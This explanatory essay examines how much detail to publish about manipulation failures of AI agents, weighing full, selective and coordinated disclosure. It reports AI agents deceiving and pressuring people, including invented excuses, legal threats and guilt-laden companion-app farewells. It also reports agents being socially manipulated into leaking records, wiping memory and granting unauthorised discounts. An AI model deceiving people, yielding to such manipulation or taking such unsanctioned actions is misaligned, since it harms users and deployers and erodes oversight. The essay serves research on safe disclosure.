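# Publishing and withholding detail on manipulation failures of social AI agents

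## What a manipulation failure is, and how much a report of one can reveal

A social agent is an AI system that acts over several steps and exchanges messages with people or other AI agents. Companies use social agents to answer customers and grant refunds, and individuals use them to write letters, pursue complaints and spend money. A manipulation failure occurs when a person or another agent talks a social agent into breaking its rules, or when the social agent itself deceives or pressures someone. Whoever finds such a failure must decide how much of it to publish. Other people need enough detail to check the finding, repair the agent or avoid it, but the same detail may let a scammer repeat the manipulation.

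### The agent and the parties around it

Definitions of "agent" vary. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that perceives its surroundings, reasons about them with some autonomy and acts toward goals that a user has set. In current products, a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, does the reasoning. The agent acts through tools that someone connects to the model, such as an e-mail account, a customer database or a payment system. A social agent reads what other people write, and its next action depends on their words.

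The model developer trains the language model. The deployer writes the agent's instructions, connects its tools and decides what it may do without asking. A shop that rents a model to answer its customers is a deployer. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls the person who configures an agent and can revoke its permissions its owner, and everyone else who talks to it a non-owner. With a personal assistant, the owner and deployer are usually the same person. Outsiders such as customers, bank clerks or strangers with an e-mail address have no authority over the agent but can send it text.

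An agent can also receive text from other agents. Vedomosti's *Искусственная помощь* (2026), a Russian newspaper article about AI failures in business, describes how the start-up Hello Patient had an AI system interview job applicants. One applicant sent an AI system in his place. The two systems agreed with each other for pages, and the interviewer gave the applicant the top mark.

The division of roles matters for disclosure because no single party can repair everything. A developer can retrain the model but may not know which tools a shop has attached to it. The shop can lower the limit on refunds but cannot retrain the model. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public repositories and concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends heavily on how the deployer set it up. The same model on the same task can fail differently in two configurations,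 so a finding about one shop's agent is partly about the model and partly about the shop's configuration.

### Two directions of failure

One example of a manipulated agent is the chatbot of a small British online shop, which answered customers between six in the evening and nine in the morning. According to Vedomosti, it worked without trouble for half a year, until a customer in February 2026 began trying to get a discount instead of asking about products. The bot offered 25 percent and, an hour later, 80 percent. The customer ordered goods worth £8,000, paid a fifth of the price and attached a screenshot of the chat. The owner woke up, cancelled the order and returned the money, and the customer threatened to sue. The story is based on the owner's account. Championat's *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*, another Russian report of it, adds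 that the bot had made up the discount code, which did not exist in the shop's system.

The clearest recent example of an agent manipulating people comes from a simulation. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, asked six AI assistants to recover £350 for a cancelled train journey after the passenger had missed the 28-day deadline for claims. According to TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could not pass the bank's identity checks and invented reasons why the passenger could not complete them herself, claiming first that she was overseas and later that she was somewhere remote with poor phone reception. Three of the six assistants threatened legal action. The user had told the assistants to try everything, whatever it took, so some of the pressure came from her, though she had not asked them to lie. Vals AI ran each model only once, in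 one scenario, so the test shows that such conduct occurs but provides far too little data to rank the models.

Systems in public use have pressured people without being instructed to. Wang and colleagues recall a journalist who, in February 2023, spent two hours trying to steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot back to ordinary search while it told him it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife.

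*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) sorts manipulation by language models into ten categories, including false authority, invented consensus and emotional pressure. For each category, the researchers gave five prompts to three models, and every model produced at least one answer that fitted. They chose prompts likely to bring out the behaviour, so the results show that it can occur but not how often. The behaviour can also arise without anyone intending it. The researchers point to training that rewards a model for answers people like, which can make it too persuasive when defending wrong claims or too ready to agree with the user.

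When one agent deceives another, a single conversation contains two failures, because one agent manipulates and the other is manipulated. Much of the writing on manipulated agents uses the term "prompt injection", but its meaning is unsettled. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves it for cases where a third party, neither the user nor the AI, slips misleading instructions into the material the model reads. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* applies it to a customer talking a company's bot out of its role. Both cases are manipulation failures.

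### How these failures differ from a software bug

Manipulation failures are hard to fix the way engineers fix most software bugs. A software bug is usually in one part of the code, so an engineer can reproduce it with the same input, find the faulty line, change it and confirm that the fault has gone.

An attacker can manipulate an agent without code, using messages that may look like any other customer's. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving something away. It compares an agent to a customer support employee who can issue refunds and whom some customers will try to mislead. Filters that sort malicious messages from honest ones usually miss mature attacks. In OpenAI's view, detecting such an attack has become the same problem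 as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

A message that fails once may also work a minute later, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack, reported to it by outside researchers, that worked 50 percent of the time in testing. Srivastav and colleagues found similar variation in models that manipulate, with the behaviour appearing in some independent runs and not in others. A single failed attempt to reproduce a published finding is therefore weak evidence against it.

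Competing models often share weaknesses. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of the ten frontier models they tested bypassed policies set by users and lifted spending caps. This doesn't prove that the same wording works on all nine, but a report about one company's agent may still expose a rival unaware of the problem. For this reason, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes that developers adopt disclosure programs to coordinate the handling of what it terms "universally transferable flaws".

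There may also be no line of code to correct. The shop's refund rule reaches the model as text, which the model interprets together with whatever the customer writes. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI conceded that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder considers that comparison misleading, but it also reports OpenAI's admission that deterministic guarantees, meaning assurances that a defence will hold every time, are "challenging". A deployer can still change the systems around the model. For example, a payment system with a fixed limit will refuse a refund above that limit whatever the agent has promised. OpenAI recommends controls of this sort, which reduce the damage but don't make the agent harder to manipulate.

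Manipulation failures differ from software bugs in degree. A report of a manipulation failure more often describes a problem that nobody yet knows how to eliminate, and that appears only some of the time and in several companies' products. But some software bugs are also intermittent, and a flaw in a shared library can affect thousands of products.

### Six levels of detail

In an invented example, an online kitchen equipment shop runs an agent that can pay refunds of up to £150 by itself. To get a refund, the customer must have returned the goods within thirty days. A researcher discovers that a customer who has returned nothing can talk the agent into paying. She can report this at six levels of detail, each adding to the one before.

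| Level | What the report on the refund agent contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Existence | A customer without a valid claim can talk the agent into a refund. |
| 2. Rate | The agent paid in 40 of 200 test conversations. |
| 3. Kind of pressure | The customer claims an authority that he does not have. |
| 4. Structure of the conversation | The order of the customer's moves, and the point at which the agent gives way. |
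| 5. Verbatim transcripts | Every word of the 200 conversations. |
| 6. Automated script | A program that conducts the conversation without human help, as often as its user likes. |

**Existence.** Knowing only that a failure exists helps the shop most. It can search its refund records, lower the £150 limit or have an employee approve payments without knowing how the trick works. The developer learns only that something is wrong. Another researcher cannot tell whether the claim is true, and false claims circulate. In spring 2026, viral posts claimed that users had turned a McDonald's customer-service bot into a free programming assistant. A source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fake. A month earlier, Chipotle had dismissed a nearly identical story about its own bot as Photoshopped.

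Swindlers learn from a report of a manipulation failure that the agent can be manipulated. Honest customers learn that its promises may be worth little, though how little depends on the courts. The British shop owner cancelled the deal his bot had made, but Air Canada had to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed him about a bereavement fare, a case that Vedomosti also recounts.

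The **rate** of failure is 20 percent if the agent gives refunds in 40 of 200 conversations. The Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to attach a confidence interval to almost every such result, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED). Here the 95 percent interval runs from about 15 to 26 percent. The developer can use the rate and its interval to rank the failure against others and to judge a repair. If a retrained model paid in 30 of 200 conversations, for example, the improvement could easily be chance. Other researchers can compare the rate with their own if they know the test conditions. The shop can calculate that its average loss per attempt is at most £30 (0.2 × £150).

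A swindler can also use the rate to work out his odds over repeated attempts. If every conversation starts afresh and the attempts are independent, a 20 percent success rate gives him a 1 − 0.8ⁿ chance of at least one refund in *n* attempts, which is 67 percent after five attempts and 89 percent after ten. However, the rate applies to the researcher's method, which a report at this level of detail does not give him. The rate is of little use to a customer with an honest claim, except for judging how soon the shop will tighten its rules.

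If a report names the kind of pressure the agent yields to, such as false claims of authority, the developer can write its own test conversations and train the agent to resist such claims. The shop can act sooner by having the agent check a person's status in the customer database and ignore what he types about himself. Researchers can try the same kind of pressure on other models. A customer can at least recognise the approach when someone offers to "help" him get a refund this way. The swindler learns what kind of pressure to try, but he still has to find words that work, and he can't tell from the report how long that will take.

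**The structure of the conversation** shows the developer where the refusal breaks down and whether the length of the exchange plays a part. If it does, the shop can hand long conversations over to an employee. This is the first level of detail that lets other researchers seriously attempt a replication. They follow the outline in their own words, and if they fail, they learn something about how much the wording matters. The customer gains nothing further, but the swindler gets a plan and, if he is a fluent liar, can supply the wording himself.

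From here on, the report contains working detail, meaning the order of steps, exact wording, scripts and tuned settings that allow a reader to repeat the manipulation.

**Verbatim transcripts** let other researchers check whether the original researcher counted correctly and whether the agent paid a refund or merely announced one. Checking the refund also requires the payment record, because an agent can make things up, as the British bot did with its discount code. The shop can look for the sentence in its own instructions that the agent misapplied. The developer can replay each conversation many times against a new version of the model. It can also train on the transcripts, but the model may then learn to resist those 200 conversations without resisting others like them. Evaluators guard against this with a held-out test set, which they keep private so that they can test a repair on items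 the developer has never seen. If the researcher used real conversations, customers' names and addresses would have to be removed before publication. The swindler can copy the messages that worked and send them to the agent.

**Automated script.** The developer can run the script thousands of times overnight and measure the failure rate before and after each repair. The shop can run it against its own configuration, since the developer's tests may have used different tools and instructions. Researchers can repeat the experiment exactly and extend it to ten other models in an afternoon. The customer has no use for the script. The swindler can use it in all the ways the others can, and he no longer needs any skill in persuasion and can approach many shops at once.

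The same ladder applies to an agent that manipulates, but the readers are in different positions. The customer is now the target, and he most needs to know the kind of pressure, since a person who has heard that agents invent deadlines or a consensus is better able to doubt such claims. The working detail is the instructions and circumstances that produce the manipulation, and the reader most likely to misuse it is a deployer who wants a pushier sales agent. That deployer may not need the help, since Srivastav and colleagues used simple methods to produce all ten of their categories in small, unmodified, freely available models.

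### Information hazards and uplift

The risk that a report will help a swindler is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines the term as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when that information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A faked screenshot falls outside the definition because it is false, even if it causes harm.

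Several of his subtypes match the levels of the refund report. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, so the transcripts and the script are data hazards. An idea hazard doesn't need such detail, because the general idea may be enough to guide a prepared reader. Sometimes just showing that something is possible encourages a reader to try it, so this hazard begins at the level of existence. An attention hazard can arise even from facts already public. An adversary has to search through many ways of doing harm to find a good one, and a warning that singles out the weakest point shortens the search.

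On this account, every level carries some hazard, and so does silence. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. He catalogues these risks but leaves weighing them against the benefits of knowledge as a separate task, which the researcher with her refund report still has to do.

For that she needs to estimate uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with a piece of information than without it. Suppose a swindler who improvises gets his refund in 5 percent of attempts, and one who copies the transcripts gets it in 20 percent. The uplift is 15 percentage points, plus the hours he saves. If improvisers already succeed in 20 percent of attempts, the transcripts don't raise the success rate, though a script could still let swindlers make many more attempts. The researcher's 200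 conversations measure only the success rate with her method, not the rate swindlers achieve unaided, and people who agree on every other fact about the refund agent can disagree about the unaided rate.

People in software security have argued over the same choice for decades. The security firm Trail of Bits warns in *5 reasons to strive for better disclosure processes* (2024) that reporting a flaw publicly, known as full disclosure, can alert attackers before a fix is ready, and it recommends a coordinated process instead. There are three main views on how to disclose manipulation failures. Supporters of full publication would release the finding with its transcripts, prompts and code, so that anyone can check it and prepare a defence. Under selective disclosure, which ISED recommends, the finder publishes the result and an outline of the method but withholds detail that could enable misuse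 or spoil the test. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can repair the flaw, then tells the public after an agreed or fixed period. This is hard to do while AI companies offer inconsistent reporting channels and restrict researchers with non-disclosure agreements, as Barton-Cooper complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

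## The case for publishing everything, transcripts included

Supporters of full publication would want the researcher with the refund agent to release all 200 conversations, her prompts and her script. Their argument comes from software security. From 1993, researchers posted flaws on Bugtraq, a public mailing list, often with code that exploited them. In a 2007 essay defending the practice, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that companies had ignored private reports while they could rely on secrecy, and began to fix flaws routinely only because researchers published them. He added that secrecy does little to stop attackers, who are good at finding flaws themselves.

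### Five premises

For social agents, the first argument for publishing everything is that it lets readers check the results. If a researcher publishes only her count of failures, readers have to trust it, and after the doubtful McDonald's and Chipotle screenshots they have reason to be wary.

Deployers also need the transcripts, because a shop can't tell from a rumour whether its own instructions contain the same gap. With open-source software, publication may be the only way to reach deployers, since nobody keeps a list of who runs it.

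Publishing transcripts also puts pressure on developers to fix flaws. A developer usually knows of more weaknesses than its staff can work on, and it gives higher priority to a flaw that journalists can quote. Customers also benefit, because they can see how an assistant treated someone else and choose a different one.

The last premise is that withholding the text protects nobody for long. A swindler can practise on a refund agent without breaking into anything, by opening a new chat as often as the shop lets him until something works.

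Most of the argument depends on whether attackers would find the method without publication. If they would, publication does almost no harm and even small benefits justify it. Otherwise, every published transcript gives someone a method they wouldn't have had, and the benefits have to be large enough to outweigh that harm.

### Six agents on two chat servers

*Agents of Chaos*, the study that distinguishes owners from non-owners, is an example of full publication. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, a memory and messaging services. Four agents used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a shell for running commands on it, an e-mail account and access to the chat platform Discord. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions.

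For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them in any way they could. They wanted to prove that weaknesses exist, which takes only one counterexample, so they did not estimate how often the agents fail. The agents were less independent than their equipment suggests. People triggered most of the agents' actions, and the agents often asked for detailed instructions, in one case after being told to act alone.

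The paper presents eleven main case studies. In seven of them, a non-owner manipulated an agent by social means.

| Kind of pressure | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Persistent requests to protect a secret | The agent disabled its own e-mail program, which its owner had to reinstall. |
| Urgency and blame | The agent handed over 124 e-mail records and the text of nine messages that had nothing to do with the person asking. |
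| An indirect request in place of a direct one | The agent disclosed a social security number that it had refused to give, along with bank and medical details. |
| Guilt | The agent deleted entries from its memory, revealed internal files and agreed to leave the server. |
| False identity | The agent wiped its memory and settings and gave an impostor administrative access. |
| Rules that an outsider controlled | The agent tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the Discord server. |
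| False identity and an invented emergency | The agent e-mailed a defamatory claim to its whole contact list. |

The other four are less clearly about manipulation. In two, non-owners used harmless-looking requests to get agents to waste computing time or storage. In another, the service behind Kimi K2.5 repeatedly cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The fourth is a success, in which one agent taught another to download research papers.

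None of the attackers needed special equipment or access to a model's internals. Shapira and colleagues conclude that low-effort social attacks may be a more immediate threat to agents in use than technical jailbreaks, the specially built inputs that dominate research on attacking models.

Five other attempts failed. Agents refused to spread a disguised malicious message to other agents, to forge the sender of an e-mail and to alter stored messages. One agent noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests of a second agent, and warned the second agent. Two agents turned away an outsider who claimed to be their owner.

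Deployers should read all of this with the set-up in mind. In the first version of their paper, dated 23 February, Shapira and colleagues reported the agents' unrestricted shell access without comparing it with OpenClaw's default settings. In the revised version on their website, they add that this access departed from the defaults and that they had not followed OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people a direct channel to an agent. An owner who follows that advice would prevent many of the non-owners in the table from contacting his agent at all.

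### What the logs add

The website publishes the full Discord logs. Each case study links to the raw conversations behind it, and eight of the eleven main ones also link to records of the agent's sessions. The Agents of Chaos *Memory Dashboard* (2026) tracks 707 edits that three of the agents made to their files in 335 sessions over 22 days.

This material has already helped with checking. The *Suggestions* page for Agents of Chaos lists corrections proposed after proofreading the paper against its logs. Each cites evidence from the logs, and one label marks claims that the logs contradict. Comments are invited from co-authors and reviewers, so the page is better evidence that records help a team correct its own work than that outsiders have checked it.

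Some results also look different once one reads the conversations. The two agents that turned away the false owner did so after asking the owner's Discord account to confirm that nobody had stolen it, and a thief in control of the account would have confirmed it too. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further support. Their refusal would appear in a table of results as a success, and a deployer who saw only the table would trust a defence that doesn't work.

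The researchers misread one exchange as it happened. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless loop of replies, and their owner panicked and took one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages to continue.

However, as with the refund agent's payments, the chat alone does not prove what an agent did. The agent that disabled its e-mail program reported that it had deleted the secret, and a reader of the chat would have no reason to doubt it. But its owner checked his mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there.

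No one can calculate a failure rate from the sixteen cases either, because Shapira and colleagues did not write up every failed attempt. With the complete logs, another researcher could at least try to count the attempts.

The written cases may be nearly as useful to deployers as the logs, because they come with guidance that deployers can act on without reading the transcripts. Shapira and colleagues suggest guarding against impersonation by putting the owner's permanent Discord user number into the agent's instructions, since anyone can change a display name. They call this a partial remedy that becomes harder to apply when an agent works across several platforms. They also match the failures they report to five of the ten categories in a list of common weaknesses published by OWASP, a software-security organisation.

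Shapira and colleagues explain why they did the study more fully than why they released the logs. They describe the work as an early warning, meant to expose risks before such agents are widely used, and they want lawyers and policymakers to consider who is responsible when an agent does harm. They also praise open-source projects for making AI accessible and transparent. In their ethics statement, they say that the most urgent harms come from powerful states and companies that use AI deliberately, and less from systems that act on their own. They place no limit on the release there, and they do not discuss whether the logs could help an attacker or whether they should have told OpenClaw and the model developers first.

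The study's design avoided some of the usual risks of publishing. The agents ran on isolated machines, the bank and medical details belonged to an invented owner, and the researchers who did the persuading in these cases are co-authors of the paper. A shop that published its real customers' chats could expose their private information.

### When the maker gains from the failure

A private report helps only if the company that receives it wants to fix the failure. The makers of companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, may not want to. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so they gain when a user who meant to leave stays.

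*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app and classified as emotionally manipulative those that, for example, appealed to guilt, hinted at something the user would miss or used the language of physical restraint.

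The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent at PolyBuzz, 57 percent at Talkie, 31 percent at Replika, 26.5 percent at Character.ai and 13.5 percent at Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so a companion app can evidently do without them. The paper's reported average of 37.4 percent leaves out Flourish, and the average over all six apps is 31 percent. The abstract also mentions 1,200 "real farewells", although no human users took part in this test. The paper describes its method in enough detail for readers to correct for both points without the transcripts.

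These replies can reach only users who say goodbye. Across three chatbots, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of real conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher among long conversations.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion the team had built, then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, participants sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion hinted at something they would miss, they sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the neutral reply. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the difference. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Losing about 80 seconds in one evening is minor, but the study did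 not follow anyone for longer.

In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated their reaction on a scale up to 100. Those who read the language of restraint rated their intention to stop using the app at 74, compared with 46 for those who read a neutral reply. The hint of something to miss, which had kept people longest, produced a rating of 43, and its difference from the neutral reply could easily be chance.

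Supporters of full publication can cite this as evidence for their view, since customers will not punish the most effective tactic unless somebody draws attention to it. But the participants rated that tactic as more manipulative than the neutral reply and were still no more inclined to leave. Telling customers what an app does may therefore change less than supporters assume, though the participants were judging an invented app and had nothing at stake.

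Regulators may apply more pressure than customers. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics fit the US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns, designs that undermine a consumer's freedom to choose. A regulator can act on a published finding even if the company would rather ignore it.

A maker could also learn from a private report which tactic holds users longest with the least resentment, but every maker can learn it from the published paper. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether designers know how their apps behave and whether the behaviour comes from training or from instructions. A maker who had not known might well respond to a private letter.

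The team made its materials, data and analysis code public, and the paper prints the tested replies word for word. The team withheld the participants' chats because of ethics board restrictions, but one participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's farewell on Reddit, where it started a discussion. So researchers may not be allowed to publish everything, and they can't be sure that what they withhold will stay private.

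### A transcript is also a script

The main objection to full publication is that the record of a successful manipulation also serves as instructions for repeating it. The Discord logs contain the researchers' messages and the agents' answers, in order. Anyone can read them, including people who would like to try the same manipulation on an agent whose owner has never heard of the study.

Supporters reply that the logs contain little that people don't already know. Rushing people, blaming them, making them feel guilty and giving a false name are everyday persuasion tactics, and swindlers used them on bank clerks and receptionists long before agents existed. Some attackers are evidently at work already. Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly* cites an investigation by the cybersecurity firm Gen Threat Labs, which found more than 18,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to attack from the internet and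 malicious instructions in almost 15 percent of them. This figure only weakly supports the reply, because it does not show how the instructions got there or whether anyone used persuasion to plant them.

The reply is more convincing for the kind of pressure than for the wording. In the case of the outsider's rules, the agent at first refused about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher revised his text until the agent complied, and eventually it did every time. Shapira and colleagues observe that its response depended on how he phrased the instructions as well as what they required. Similarly, several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded. They all knew the tactic, but most had not found a version that worked, and a swindler can now copy one from the logs.

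How much time the logs would save a swindler is uncertain. They cover two models and one program as they were in February 2026, and wording that worked then may fail on later versions. But everyday persuasion takes a swindler time with every victim, whereas he could give the logs to a language model and have it approach many agents at once. Without measurements of how much the logs help swindlers, neither side can show that it is right about the balance of benefits and harms.

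The objection is weaker for companion apps. The manipulative wording came from the apps, so printing it teaches their makers nothing. A new competitor could copy the lines, but a competent copywriter could also write them in an afternoon. Makers might learn from how the tactics rank, but that ranking is in the study's results, so withholding the transcripts would not hide it.

Supporters also have to explain what public pressure is supposed to achieve when an agent has been manipulated. On Bugtraq, the hope was that publication would force a company to write a patch, after which the published code lost much of its value to attackers. Shapira and colleagues regard prompt injection as a structural feature of language models, not a bug that a developer can fix. Pressure can still persuade a company to restrict an agent's tools or cap its payments. But if the agent remains open to the same manipulation,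 the transcript stays useful to attackers long after the company has responded.

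## The case for publishing the finding and withholding the working detail

If swindlers can use a transcript for as long as an agent remains open to the same manipulation, one answer is to leave the transcript out of the public report. Under selective disclosure, the researcher with the refund agent would tell everyone that it paid in 40 of 200 test conversations and that false claims of authority worked on it. Only a smaller group could read the conversations.

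The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for publishing the finding and withholding the working detail in its guidance on ISED's website. Britain's AI Security Institute, which belongs to the same international network, called the guidance "a case for maximum transparency" in its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By default, evaluators should publish what a test was for, how it worked, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are and any conflicts of interest. They need a specific reason to withhold anything.

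### Who would see what

ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result. Trusted bodies, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent overseers, may receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers and system owners, such as the shop with the refund agent, may need everything about a weakness to repair it.

The guidance also names three kinds of material to withhold, and each is sensitive for its own reason.

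Some datasets are dangerous because of the knowledge in them. To test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, evaluators may need detailed questions about building one, with correct answers. Those answers would help a criminal who never uses an AI model, and fixing a model doesn't make them safe. ISED would share such a dataset only with vetted recipients who need it, and would tell everyone else how the evaluators built and validated it.

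Insights from adversarial testing, in which evaluators deliberately attack a model, are dangerous because people can use them against that model. Publishing them in full would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". The developer should see this material early, since making the model resist the method reduces the danger.

Even harmless test items may need protection. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of public text, and a model trained on a test can pass it without having learned what the test measures, a problem called contamination. Evaluators sometimes add a unique piece of text, called a canary string, to a dataset to help them detect whether a model has trained on it, but keeping public text out of training data is difficult. A developer can also use published items to generate many similar ones. ISED therefore argues that only withholding a large share of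 the items reduces the risk substantially, but it doesn't specify how large.

Preventing misuse and protecting a test call for different cuts, and they conflict over the developer. To prevent misuse, the researcher hides her transcripts from the public and gives them to the developer. To protect the test, she has to hide them from the developer above all. She can do both if she splits the 200 conversations at random before anyone else sees them. Applied to the refund agent, the advice would divide the material roughly like this:

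| Material | Public | Trusted body | Developer and shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, confidence interval, test conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kind of pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100 transcripts for repairing the agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| 100 transcripts for testing the repair | No | Yes | No |

The two kinds of secrecy also end at different times. An evaluator who retires a test can publish its harmless items the same day, but a working manipulation stays dangerous as long as any agent in use is vulnerable to it.

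SecureBio, an independent evaluator of the biological risks of AI models, protects its tests more strictly than is proposed in this table. According to its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, it gives firms no solutions or scoring information for its private tests and reports only summary statistics, so that developers cannot target specific tasks. This works for measuring what a model knows, but a developer trying to stop an agent from paying scammers could do very little with a summary statistic.

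### Taking the exploit out of the record

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security research, gives similar but more concrete advice for tests of agents. It recommends publishing aggregate metrics and sanitized traces, which are records of an agent's steps with the sensitive parts removed. It advises leaving out exploit strings, the exact text that triggers a failure, and any tool settings that would allow immediate misuse. For security flaws, it recommends releasing the details in stages.

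Qi and colleagues are more open about traces than ISED, which would keep from the public every feature of a protocol or test set that could help a malicious actor. They want each report to include representative failures, labelled with the stage at which the agent went wrong, such as reading its input, planning or using a tool. They also want evaluators to describe what the attackers could do, including how much social engineering the test allowed.

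A sanitized trace can show what an agent did, which a rate alone cannot. Qi and colleagues propose logging each tool call, the permission check and the result. A reader could then see that the refund agent called the payment system, and for how much, without reading what the customer wrote.

However, the advice fits software exploits better than persuasion. If an attack depends on one odd string of characters, the rest of the record is nearly useless to an attacker without it. A swindler's messages are ordinary sentences, and their order may matter as much as their wording. If the researcher replaces each message with a label such as "claims authority", the trace still shows the order of the swindler's moves, which is itself working detail. If she also removes the order, she has little left to publish beyond the rate and the kind of pressure.

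*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly reported agent failures, is an example of selective disclosure. It includes only the short excerpts that readers need to verify that a record belongs, and it adds no new attack text. It links to the original sources and provides the data and code behind every statistic, so readers can check its counts. Its compilers admit that the registry may still make research on exploits easier to find. They refuse to calculate attack success rates from the counts because public reports of failures don't show how many conversations went well.

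### What readers miss without the transcripts

The chief weakness of selective disclosure is that readers can't check the withheld detail. A count of manipulation failures depends on how someone classified each conversation, and the classification can mislead even when nobody has made a mistake. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audited automated detectors that label agents' behaviour. Some labels were correct under the detector's own rules but still gave an incomplete or misleading picture of what the agent had done. The agents were solving arithmetic and chemistry problems, and rules for recognising manipulation are harder to write than rules for arithmetic.

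Readers also need to know the scenario in which a model was tested. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in six settings, including bargaining, sales and sorting e-mail. For five of the settings, they ranked the models by how much each one manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales.

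An evaluator who hides the scenario to protect the test may therefore publish a rate that nobody can apply. In a game about a shared resource, Zaman and colleagues found that the models' behaviour depended mainly on their instructions, which ranged from prohibiting manipulation to permitting it. A report can avoid part of the problem by stating which kind of instruction the agent had, without printing the text.

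### Ways to check a redacted report

The easiest remedy is for evaluators to state whether their redactions materially affect their conclusions, as SecureBio undertakes to do. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for removal but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings. Readers would then know whether the evaluator thinks the conclusions depend on withheld detail, but they would have no evidence that the evaluator counted correctly.

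A list of what was withheld tells readers more than a general assurance that nothing important is missing. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents inside four large AI companies, METR stated that, except where noted, it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, was more specific in an online comment, which listed the missing material as details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report.

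Readers have better grounds for trusting a redacted report if an outside reviewer has read the missing passages. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed METR the full text of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR examined all five redactions and agreed that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought some information in one passage could be public.

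Through private access, METR also learned of a problem with a published number. Anthropic said that its experiments on the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological flaws, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. Readers could not have learned this from the public report, even without redactions.

A trusted body can go further and repeat the test. If the refund researcher gave a government institute her transcripts, payment records and script, it could check her count of 40 payments and run 200 new conversations. Allowing for chance, 31 payments in the new run would be consistent with her result, but 5 would not. Agreement would show that the failure is real and that the rate roughly holds for the version tested. Another shop, whose agent has different instructions and tools, still couldn't use that rate to work out how often its own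 agent fails.

Such bodies are beginning to hold test material. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the American standards agency NIST has started a programme of independent evaluations on datasets it keeps hidden. But outside groups still rarely repeat evaluations. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 percent in about half the cases. These figures describe benchmarks in general, but they give little reason to accept a single unrepeated manipulation rate.

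Unlike a replication, an audit can examine the company's records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. Company boards and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or redacted version. An auditor with access to real conversation logs could estimate how often manipulation happens in use, which a test with invented customers cannot show.

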